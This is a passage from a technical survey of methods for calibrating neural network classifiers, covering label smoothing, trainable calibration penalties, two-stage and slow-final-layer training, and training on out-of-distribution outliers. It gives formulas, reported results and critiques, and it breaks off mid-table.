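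This is surprising at first, because the softened target $(1-\alpha)\pi_k + \alpha/K$ keeps the order of the true probabilities. A perfectly fitted network would rank its predictions as before. Real networks fit some inputs better than others, and the harm comes from that difference. Subtracting the cross-entropy gradient from the smoothed one leaves the extra push that smoothing applies to each logit:

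$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{LS}}}{\partial z_k} - \frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_k} = \alpha\Bigl(\pi_k - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)$$

Label smoothing can lower the confidence of a correct prediction more than that of a prediction that is probably wrong. For example, suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its predictions for two images in a ten-class problem, with $\alpha = 0.1$. If the first prediction is certainly right ($\pi = 1$), smoothing pushes the predicted class's logit down with a strength of 0.09. If the second has a true probability of only 0.2 ($\pi = 0.2$), the strength is 0.01.

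Xia and colleagues made the problem easier to see by adding ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes, to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The labels remain valid, but the networks fit the drawings less well. The table covers the 9,088 most confident predictions, which are 10% of the total.

| Training | Errors on photographs | Errors on drawings | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
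| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Label smoothing lowered the overall error rate, so comparing accuracy would have favoured the networks whose confidence scores were worst at separating correct predictions from errors. Many published ImageNet models use label smoothing by default, and Xia and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some very accurate models do poorly at selective classification.

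Their remedy needs no retraining. It ranks predictions by the largest logit divided by the overall size of the logits:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_k v_k}{\bigl(\sum_k |v_k|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

where $v$ is the vector of logits minus their mean, and a search on validation data sets $p$. The method works because smoothing leaves a trace in the logits. Among predictions with the same confidence, wrong ones tend to have a higher largest logit, since smoothing pushed it down less. The softmax discards this trace, because adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the probabilities. Logits of (5, 1, 1) and (7, 3, 3), for example, give the same confidence. Without subtracting the mean, and with $p = 2$, their scores are 0.96 and 0.86, so the prediction with the higher logit ranks as less certain. Subtracting the mean would cancel this particular shift, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the mean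 is already close to zero, and the differences that matter lie in the few largest logits.

The normalized score recovered most of the lost ability to rank right predictions above wrong ones in networks trained with smoothing. It barely improved the ranking in networks trained with cross-entropy, whose right and wrong predictions have similar largest logits at the same confidence. The score can be used to decide which predictions to withhold, but it can't replace a calibrated confidence because it isn't a probability.

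## Training with a calibration penalty or a built-in calibrator

Label smoothing and focal loss make a network less confident without checking whether its confidence is too high. A calibration penalty $C$ measures the mismatch on each training batch, and training minimizes it together with a classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda C$$

Another approach uses the last layers as a built-in calibrator instead of adding a penalty. It trains them separately from the rest of the network, or more slowly.

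### Why ECE fails as a training loss

ECE is difficult to use as a training penalty because gradient descent needs a loss that responds to small changes in the weights, and most parts of ECE don't. Accuracy stays constant until a predicted class changes. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) points out that bin membership has a gradient of zero inside a bin and an undefined gradient at its edge. Only the average confidence in a bin changes smoothly, and its gradient moves all confidences in the bin in the same direction, whether the predictions are right or wrong.

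ECE can also jump when a small change in confidence moves a prediction across a bin edge. Suppose one bin ends at 0.8, and a batch contains a correct prediction with confidence just below 0.8 and a wrong one with confidence 0.81. The two bins have gaps of 0.20 and 0.81, so the ECE is 0.505. If the first confidence moves just above 0.8, both predictions share a bin with an accuracy of 0.5 and an average confidence of 0.805, and the ECE drops to 0.305.

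### A penalty on pairs of predictions

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, avoid bins by comparing predictions in pairs. Let $r_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. On a batch of $n$ examples, their maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) is given by

$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j), \qquad k(r, r') = e^{-|r-r'|/h}$$

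The kernel $k$ is 1 for equal confidences and shrinks as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $h$. With $h = 0.2$, it is 0.14 for confidences of 0.95 and 0.55, so errors at these two levels hardly offset each other. If ten predictions all have a confidence of 0.9 and nine are right, nine of the errors are 0.1 and one is −0.9. They sum to zero, so the penalty is zero. If eight are right, the MMCE is 0.1, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy.

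*h-calibration* (2025) explains that, with unlimited data, MMCE is the largest average of $(c - r)f(r)$ over smooth functions $f$ of limited size. If the network is calibrated, this average is zero for every $f$, so MMCE is zero. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) restates the result that MMCE is zero only for a calibrated network. Calibration here means top-class calibration, since the formula ignores the other classes.

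Most experiments use a weighted version, which *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* (2024) adds to cross-entropy. It averages over right and wrong predictions separately, so that a few errors count as much as many correct predictions. With $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong predictions, the squared penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n_-^2}\sum_{\text{wrong } i,j} r_i r_j k_{ij} + \frac{1}{n_+^2}\sum_{\text{right } i,j}(1-r_i)(1-r_j)k_{ij} - \frac{2}{n_+n_-}\sum_{\substack{\text{right } i\\ \text{wrong } j}}(1-r_i)\,r_j k_{ij}$$

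where $k_{ij} = k(r_i, r_j)$. This weighting moves the minimum away from calibration. If all confidences equal $r$, the expression simplifies to $(2r-1)^2$, which is lowest at $r = 0.5$ whatever the accuracy. The ten calibrated predictions at 0.9 now get a penalty of 0.8 instead of 0.

A penalty that pulls confidence towards 0.5 can help an overconfident network and harm others, and both effects appear in later tests. On CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer ResNet, MMCE lowered ECE from 0.126 to 0.090 in *Meta-Calibration* (Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales, 2021) and from 0.144 to 0.060 in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*. But in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026), where the network was better calibrated to begin with, MMCE raised ECE from 0.060 to 0.087. When Hebbalaguppe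 and colleagues added MMCE to focal loss on CIFAR-10 in 2022, ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.134.

### Soft bins and soft accuracy

Karandikar and colleagues keep the bins but let each prediction belong partly to several of them. If bin $j$ has its centre at $\xi_j$, a prediction with confidence $r$ belongs to it with weight

$$u_j(r) = \frac{e^{-(r-\xi_j)^2/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{-(r-\xi_m)^2/\tau}}$$

With ten equal bins and $\tau = 0.01$, a prediction at 0.81 gives 48% of its weight to the bin centred at 0.85, 39% to the one at 0.75, and most of the rest to the next two. As $\tau$ shrinks, the soft bins approach ordinary ones. The penalty is ECE with these weights in place of whole counts:

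$$\text{soft-binned ECE} = \sum_j \frac{S_j}{N}\,|A_j - C_j|, \qquad S_j = \sum_i u_j(r_i)$$

where $A_j$ and $C_j$ are the weighted accuracy and confidence of bin $j$.

Accuracy still has no gradient here. Bohdal and colleagues soften it too, by counting how many classes have a higher logit than the true class $y$. A steep S-shaped function $\sigma$, which rises from 0 to 1, replaces each yes-or-no comparison:

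$$\text{soft accuracy} = \max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_{j\neq y}\sigma\bigl(s(z_j - z_y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

When $s$ is large, this is nearly 1 if the true class leads clearly and nearly 0 if another class does. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that this version approximates ECE better than soft-binned ECE does and gives better-calibrated networks.

Karandikar and colleagues obtained their best results with a different penalty. It sorts predictions by whether they are right and whether they are certain, meaning that their entropy is low. It then penalizes the two undesirable groups, right but uncertain ($n_{RU}$) and wrong but certain ($n_{WC}$):

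$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{n_{RU} + n_{WC}}{n_{RC} + n_{WU}}\right)$$

An earlier version of this penalty weighted each wrong prediction by one minus its confidence. Making a confident error more confident therefore lowered the penalty, and the resulting networks were poorly calibrated. Karandikar and colleagues removed these weights and replaced the sharp entropy threshold with a smooth one. Across datasets and classification losses, their revised penalty reduced ECE most consistently, followed by MMCE and then soft-binned ECE. On CIFAR-100, their approach lowered ECE by 82% and accuracy by 0.7%, both in relative terms.

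All of these penalties need other settings besides the weight $\lambda$, such as a kernel width or a number of bins. *ESD* (2023) proposes a penalty whose only setting is $\lambda$.

### Matching class frequencies

The penalty of Hebbalaguppe and colleagues (2022), called MDCA for "multi-class difference in confidence and accuracy", needs no bins or kernel. For each class, it compares the average predicted probability in a batch with the share of examples that carry that label:

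$$\text{MDCA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ik} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_{ik}\right|$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability of class $k$ for example $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is its label. The labels are constants, so the gradient runs only through the probabilities. No step involves accuracy. The penalty covers all classes, including those the network doesn't predict.

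MDCA's main weakness is that errors on different examples can cancel, because it is in effect classwise calibration error with a single bin. In a batch of two examples labeled A and B, a network might predict B and A, each with probability 1. The average predicted probability and the label frequency are then both 0.5 for each class, so MDCA is zero. Yet both predictions are wrong, and their ECE is 1, the worst possible value. MDCA therefore has to be combined with a classification loss that penalizes errors on individual examples, such as cross-entropy, which would be infinite here.

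Cross-entropy already has part of MDCA's effect. If the last layer has an additive bias for each class, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the bias of class $k$ is exactly the difference inside MDCA's absolute-value bars. Training therefore already pushes the average probabilities towards the label frequencies, which may be why adding MDCA to cross-entropy sometimes achieves little.

The table shows ECE before and after Hebbalaguppe and colleagues added MDCA to three losses. For PACS, which contains seven kinds of object in four styles, they trained on the photographs and averaged the results for art, cartoons and sketches.

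| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer ResNet | 0.043 → 0.017 | 0.063 → 0.043 | 0.018 → 0.009 |
| CIFAR-100, 56-layer ResNet | 0.093 → 0.090 | 0.089 → 0.015 | 0.023 → 0.007 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 34-layer ResNet | 0.149 → 0.142 | 0.060 → 0.059 | 0.023 → 0.020 |
| 20 News (articles) | 0.148 → 0.165 | 0.035 → 0.173 | 0.134 → 0.166 |
| PACS, 18-layer ResNet | 0.327 → 0.282 | 0.157 → 0.150 | 0.272 → 0.197 |

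The paper mainly compares focal loss with MDCA to the version of focal loss whose exponent depends on the true class's probability. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.0072 with MDCA and 0.0190 with the other method. Wang's rough noise floor for 10,000 test images at this error rate is about 0.03, so a difference this small is weak evidence. The difference was much clearer across the PACS styles, where the average ECEs were 0.1971 and 0.2428 respectively. But plain label smoothing did better there, at 0.157, and all the networks classified less than 40% of the images correctly.

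MDCA made ECE worse on news articles with all three losses. In the 2026 tests by Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, focal loss with MDCA had an ECE of 0.057 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.060 for plain cross-entropy. The large gains of 2022 therefore seem to depend on the network and the training setup.

### When the training data look calibrated

If a network classifies all its training data correctly with confidence near 1, its ECE, MMCE and MDCA on those data are close to zero, even if it is badly overconfident on new data, as the network trained with Muon was. A penalty computed on the training data therefore does not reveal the overconfidence. Before the fit is perfect, the penalty can even raise confidence, because higher confidence on correctly classified examples is closer to their accuracy of 1.

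Karandikar and colleagues also ran into this problem and changed their training procedure for networks that memorize the training set. Bohdal and colleagues' solution, which they call meta-calibration, measures calibration on held-out batches and uses it to adjust the strength of label smoothing. Each class $c$ has its own strength $\omega_c$. At each step, the method

1. smooths the labels of a training batch with the current strengths and computes the cross-entropy update of the network;
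2. measures soft ECE on a held-out batch after this update;
3. follows the gradient of that error back through the update and adjusts the strengths.

To save computation, the gradient in the last step goes only through the final layer's update. The held-out examples influence how strongly the labels are smoothed but don't train the network's weights directly.

An experiment with an 18-layer ResNet separates the effect of the penalty from that of the held-out data.

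| Training | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.0% | 0.042 | 22.9% | 0.088 |
| Cross-entropy plus soft ECE on training data | 10.2% | 0.038 | 29.5% | 0.044 |
| Smoothing adjusted by held-out log loss | 5.2% | 0.015 | 24.3% | 0.047 |
| Smoothing adjusted by held-out soft ECE | 5.2% | 0.014 | 24.0% | 0.034 |
| Smoothing adjusted by held-out MMCE | 5.3% | 0.377 | 23.9% | 0.261 |

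Adding a soft ECE penalty on the training data doubled the error rate on CIFAR-10 and hardly improved calibration. Adjusting the smoothing on held-out data worked much better, even with log loss in place of soft ECE, so most of the gain came from the held-out data rather than the penalty.

The failure in the last row is consistent with the use of weighted MMCE. If all the calibration error there is underconfidence, the average confidence was about 0.57 on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 on CIFAR-100, close to the 0.5 that the weighted penalty favours. Bohdal and colleagues used the weighted version elsewhere in the paper but don't specify which version they used here.

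For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, meta-calibration lowered ECE from 0.126 to 0.033, while a fixed smoothing strength of 0.05 gave 0.059. The error rate rose from 22.4% to 23.3%, perhaps partly because the network trained on 80% of the original training images instead of 90%. The differences between methods shrank after temperature scaling. However, meta-calibration can prepare a network for a specific change in its inputs, such as image corruption. When Bohdal and colleagues corrupted the held-out images during training, average ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 test images fell from 0.138 to 0.094.

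### Retraining the last layers

*Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks* (Jordahn and Olmos, 2024) proposes a two-stage training method that leaves the loss and data unchanged. The first stage trains the whole network as usual. The second freezes the feature-extraction layers, resets the final classification layers to random values and retrains them on the same data. A variational version also replaces the final hidden layer's fixed outputs with a probability distribution and averages the network's predictions over samples from it.

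Two-stage training is based on the idea that training the classification layers together with the rest of the network makes them overconfident. Later results vary widely. In the stochastic masking paper, two-stage training lowered the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 0.144 to 0.110, and the variational version lowered it to 0.048. On CIFAR-10, both slightly increased the ECE.

The masking paper proposes a more elaborate second stage. It replaces the classifier with a new two-layer one and randomly switches off some of its connections during training. If $h$ is the frozen feature vector and $W$ the new weights, the logits are

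$$z = h\,(M \odot W), \qquad M_{ij} = 1 \text{ with probability } q, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. (This is the paper's simplified notation for the two-layer classifier.) After each pass through the data, the method adjusts the share of connections that stay active:

$$q_{\text{new}} = q + \text{clip}\bigl(\text{confidence} - \gamma \cdot \text{accuracy},\, -\eta,\, \eta\bigr)$$

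The clip function keeps each change no larger than $\eta$, which shrinks during training. The method measures confidence and accuracy on the training set rather than on held-out data. It therefore multiplies the accuracy by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which reflects a guess about how much accuracy will drop on new data.

Stochastic masking had the lowest ECE in all nine comparisons. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, it lowered ECE from 0.179 to 0.014 and added about 5% to training time. Each result comes from a single random seed. The source of the gain is also unclear. In a step-by-step test on CIFAR-100, random masks alone lowered ECE from 0.160 to 0.131, and blocking the gradients of masked weights lowered it further to 0.029. But by the formula above, a masked weight doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient should already be zero.

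Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues also use two stages, but change the first. They train the features with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, then freeze the features and train a classifier on them with a calibration loss. On a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes, this lowered the ECE of MMCE training from 0.259 to 0.079 and raised accuracy from 49% to 56%. The same change raised Mixup's ECE from 0.061 to 0.188, so better features don't guarantee better calibration.

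### Calibration in One Go

*Calibration in One Go*, a paper from October 2026, combines the two stages by training the calibrator and the rest of the network at different speeds. Both parts use the same batch and the same cross-entropy loss $L$:

$$\theta_{\text{cal}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{cal}} - \lambda_c \nabla_{\theta_{\text{cal}}} L, \qquad \theta_{\text{net}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{net}} - \lambda_f \nabla_{\theta_{\text{net}}} L, \qquad \lambda_c < \lambda_f$$

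The calibrator parameters $\theta_{\text{cal}}$ can be a temperature, a matrix or extra layers. In the simplest version, the calibrator is the network's own final layer, so the method adds no parameters. On CIFAR-100, the learning rate was 0.00001 for that layer and 0.001 for the others.

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera derive the rule from a leader-follower game in which the calibrator moves first and anticipates how the network will respond. But if both players minimize the same loss on the same data, the game has the same best solutions as ordinary joint training, so any benefit must come from the path training takes and where it stops. A slow final layer could plausibly limit the logit growth that causes overconfidence.

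The main experiments used a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number images. Each cell gives accuracy, log loss and Brier score.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% / 0.32 / 0.07 | 90.5% / 0.64 / 0.17 | 65.0% / 2.98 / 0.60 |
| Temperature scaling | 95.8% / 0.19 / 0.07 | 90.5% / 0.38 / 0.15 | 65.0% / 1.78 / 0.53 |
| Label smoothing | 96.0% / 0.23 / 0.07 | 90.1% / 0.43 / 0.16 | 65.8% / 1.58 / 0.48 |
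| Variational two-stage training | 94.7% / 0.21 / 0.08 | 90.3% / 0.34 / 0.15 | 52.7% / 1.81 / 0.61 |
| Slow final layer | 95.8% / 0.16 / 0.06 | 89.9% / 0.38 / 0.16 | 70.5% / 1.08 / 0.41 |
| Slow final layer and label smoothing | 96.3% / 0.21 / 0.07 | 89.9% / 0.38 / 0.16 | 72.7% / 1.31 / 0.41 |

The slow final layer made by far the largest difference on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose by 5.4 points, log loss fell by almost two thirds, and ECE with ten bins fell from 0.266 to 0.080. On CIFAR-10, the method only matched temperature scaling on log loss, and ordinary matrix scaling did better than both, with a log loss of 0.28.

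The CIFAR-100 result is hard to attribute to the slow final layer. Ordinary training used a learning rate of 0.0001 throughout the network, whereas the new method used 0.001 for most layers and divided its rates by ten every ten epochs. After 50 epochs, the main rate had fallen to 0.00000001, so training had practically stopped well before the nominal 300 epochs. That alone could reduce overconfidence, which tends to build up late in training. The comparison did not include an ordinary network trained with the same schedule and main rate.

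Temperature scaling also did suspiciously badly on CIFAR-100, leaving an ECE of 0.189. Guo and colleagues used it in 2017 to lower the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on the same data to 0.013. If the temperature was poorly fitted here, the comparison exaggerates the new method's advantage.

A smaller test with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 used a main learning rate of 0.0001 for both approaches. The slow final layer lowered log loss from 0.81 to 0.76, the same as temperature scaling, and raised accuracy from 73.5% to 75.0%. Training a temperature along with the network left the log loss at 0.81. The slow final layer's modest gains here may be closer to the effect of the different speeds alone.

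The method is more convenient when one network has many tasks. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, post-hoc calibration required 40 separate corrections, while this method needed only one extra learning rate. It raised average accuracy from 89.9% to 90.8% and lowered log loss from 0.23 to 0.21.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, whose labels remain valid, the slow final layer was only 68.8% accurate, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training. Its log loss was better than the uncorrected network's (1.57 against 2.03), but its Brier score was worse (0.50 against 0.45). Temperature scaling and label smoothing did better on both scores and kept almost all the accuracy.

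The paper also tested whether low confidence identifies images from other datasets that belong to none of the known classes. The table gives the AUROC for separating these images from images of the known classes.

| Trained on | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Slow final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.948 | 0.806 | 0.966 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.840 | 0.722 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.719 | 0.744 | 0.685 |

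Label smoothing did much worse than ordinary training on SVHN and CIFAR-10, even though it had improved log loss on familiar images from both datasets. The order was reversed on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing did better than ordinary training and the slow final layer did worse.

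## Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs

Nearly all the training methods described so far use only familiar data, so they don't control how confident the network is on unfamiliar inputs. The methods in this section also train on out-of-distribution inputs, or outliers, and penalize confidence on them. Unless stated otherwise, these inputs belong to none of the network's classes.

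### Why confidence rises far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for most standard networks, confidence tends to 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The theorem covers networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs (units that turn a number $t$ into $\max(0, t)$) and pooling. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input, $z = Vx + a$. The proof has three steps.

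1. Follow the ray $\alpha x$ outwards as $\alpha$ grows. A ray that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, and there are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the ray stays in one region.
2. In that region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. If no two rows are identical, then for almost every direction $x$ one class has a steeper slope than all the others.
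3. The gap between that class and every other class therefore grows without limit, and its probability tends to 1:

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_l)\cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_l)}} \;\to\; 1$$

The only condition is that the rows differ, and ordinary training is very unlikely to violate it in all the outer regions.

Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 0.1 times the distance from the origin. Its confidence is 0.73 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 100. A temperature of 10 would lower the confidence at distance 100 to 0.73, but the confidence at distance 1,000 would still be 0.99995. A fixed temperature only moves the overconfidence further from the origin, and one this large would also lower the confidence on familiar inputs.

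The softmax alone does not cause overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. These functions fade with distance, so far from the training data all logits approach zero and the probabilities approach $1/K$ for $K$ classes.

Images have pixel values between 0 and 1, so no ray stays within the space of images forever. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network will be highly confident on any image, but it doesn't rule this out either. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1, which takes many pixels out of the valid range. When they moved those pixels back into the range, confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

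### Noise and its most confident neighbours

The simplest remedy mixes noise images $x'$ into each training batch and penalizes the highest log-probability that the network gives them:

$$L = -\ln p_y(x) + \lambda \max_k \ln p_k(x')$$

The penalty is lowest when the network assigns probability $1/K$ to each of the $K$ classes. Half of each batch was noise, which Hein and colleagues made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, and then blurring the result.

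Low confidence on sampled noise leaves confident images close by. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) therefore searches around each noise image for the most confident variant and applies the penalty there:

$$L = -\ln p_y(x) + \lambda \max_{\|x''-x'\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \ln p_k(x'')$$

Each pixel can change by at most 0.3, and the search takes 40 gradient steps per noise image. The table shows the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10. For "worst nearby noise", the search at test time took 200 steps.

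| Test inputs | Ordinary training | Noise penalty | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst nearby noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| *Test error on CIFAR-10* | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.4% |

ACET removed the overconfidence on noise without raising the test error, but it had no effect on the network's confidence on photographs of unknown objects. A network can learn to recognize noise without learning anything about the boundaries of its known classes. ACET worked better on a network that classifies house numbers, lowering its average confidence on images of classrooms from 0.72 to 0.15.

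ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them. In the scaling experiment, ACET raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

### Generated outliers near the boundary

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, argued that outliers are most useful when they lie just outside the training data. Their loss applies the penalty from label smoothing, with $u$ again the uniform distribution, to outliers only:

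$$L = -\ln p_y(x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(u \,\|\, p(x')\bigr)$$

An experiment with two classes of points in a plane illustrated the idea. When the network was trained with 100 outliers scattered over a large square, it stayed overconfident in areas close to the data. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller square around the data, its confidence was low everywhere in the large square except where the data lay.

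To produce such outliers for images, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator $G$, which makes artificial images from random numbers $r$, and a discriminator $D$, which learns to estimate the probability that an image is real. The generator minimizes

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(u\,\|\,p(G(r))\bigr) + \ln\bigl(1 - D(G(r))\bigr)$$

The first term pushes the generator toward images the classifier is unsure about, and the second keeps those images similar to real data. Training updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn.

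The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that a CIFAR-10 network detected by its low confidence in them, using a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | House numbers as outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 13.7% | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |
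| *Accuracy on CIFAR-10* | 80.1% | 80.6% | 81.4% |

When a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs was trained with house numbers as outliers, it learned to detect house numbers but no other unfamiliar images. When the roles were swapped, the network detected at least 99.9% of every unfamiliar set, including sets it had never seen. Training with generated outliers gave more even results across the unfamiliar sets, but the network still treated most unfamiliar images as familiar. Lee and colleagues also tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar set, which a real user could not do.

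The method assumes that low confidence at the boundary spreads outwards. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) tested this with two classes in a plane and outliers in a narrow band around them. The network was unsure in the band but highly confident about many points further away. This is expected from the ReLU theorem, since outliers near the data need not change the slopes of the logits in the outer regions. The earlier illustration may have had a better result because its outliers filled a whole square.

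Vernekar and colleagues also found that the generated points covered only part of the boundary. Lee and colleagues had shown generated points covering the boundary well, but their classifier had been trained on outliers before the generator started. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) proposes another way to generate outliers, and in a similar test these outliers surrounded the data more completely.

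Vernekar and colleagues recommend training the network to put outliers in an extra "reject" class instead of giving them uniform targets. Confidence can still approach 1 far from the data, but ideally for the reject class. This worked on two-dimensional data, though they have no proof that it always will. In Lee and colleagues' image experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a reject class, using house numbers as outliers, detected 0.0% of the images in each outlier set not used in training. That was even worse than the roughly 10% detected with uniform targets.

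### Real images as outliers

Outlier exposure replaces noise and generated images with a large, varied collection of real data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use the loss

$$L = -\ln p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k(x')$$

This loss differs from Lee and colleagues' loss only by a constant, so the main innovation is the data. For CIFAR and SVHN networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. For larger images, they came from ImageNet classes that were not used in the tests. Most of the image networks were first trained normally, then for ten more epochs with outliers.

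The table shows the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Each row is an average over eight or nine sets of unfamiliar images.

| Familiar data | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

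The CIFAR-10 network's error rate rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start lowered it to 4.26%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the GAN method, using the same setting for every unfamiliar dataset. On CIFAR-10, the GAN method raised the false-alarm rate from 32% to 37%, and adding outlier exposure lowered it to 12%.

The variety of the outlier images matters more than their number. Using 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as using many more, but CIFAR-10's ten classes were nearly useless as outliers for a CIFAR-100 network. Using training images with added noise as outliers didn't help either, because the network memorized the noise pattern.

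The averages hide failures on unfamiliar images that closely resemble the familiar ones. For the CIFAR-100 network, the false-alarm rate against CIFAR-10 images fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For the Places365 network, it stayed at about 87% against 69 other kinds of scene. The CIFAR tests may also be easier than they look, because both CIFAR sets were drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, which also supplied the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the outliers, but similar pictures probably remained.

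### Low confidence with a proof

Outlier exposure has a simple optimum. Let $f_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of training data and outliers at $x$, and let $\pi_k(x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ for familiar data. The loss is lowest when

$$p_k(x) = \frac{f_{\text{in}}(x)\,\pi_k(x) + \lambda f_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{f_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda f_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Where both densities are close to zero, the loss hardly constrains the output, and a ReLU network can be as confident as before. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, therefore build the formula into the model. An ordinary network supplies the class probabilities $\pi_k$, and two Gaussian mixtures, with 100 components each, supply the densities. They train the network and both mixtures together.

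The guarantee depends on making every Gaussian in the outlier mixture wider than every Gaussian in the familiar one. Far from the data the wider density is then much larger, so the ratio $b = f_{\text{in}}/(\lambda f_{\text{out}})$ tends to zero. Whatever the network computes, its confidence can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + Kb}{1 + b}$$

In an example with ten classes, ten input dimensions and $\lambda = 1$, familiar inputs and outliers are each modelled by one Gaussian. The two Gaussians have the same centre, with standard deviations of 1 for familiar inputs and 2 for outliers. Familiar inputs typically lie about 3.2 from the centre, where the cap on confidence is 0.96. The cap falls to 0.17 at a distance of 5 and to 0.101 at 6, where the prediction must be almost uniform. The same reasoning gives a cap for a whole ball of inputs, using the largest possible familiar density and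 the smallest possible outlier density in the ball.

Meinke and Hein computed such balls around 200 noise images and searched inside them for images on which the network was confident. The second column below gives the share of searches that found an image with higher confidence than the median familiar image. The last two columns give the AUROC for telling ordinary unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 images. All methods that needed outliers used the tiny web images, except the GAN method, which also required a different, less accurate type of network.

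| Training on CIFAR-10 | Test error | Searches that succeeded | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.6% | 100% | 0.873 | 0.958 |
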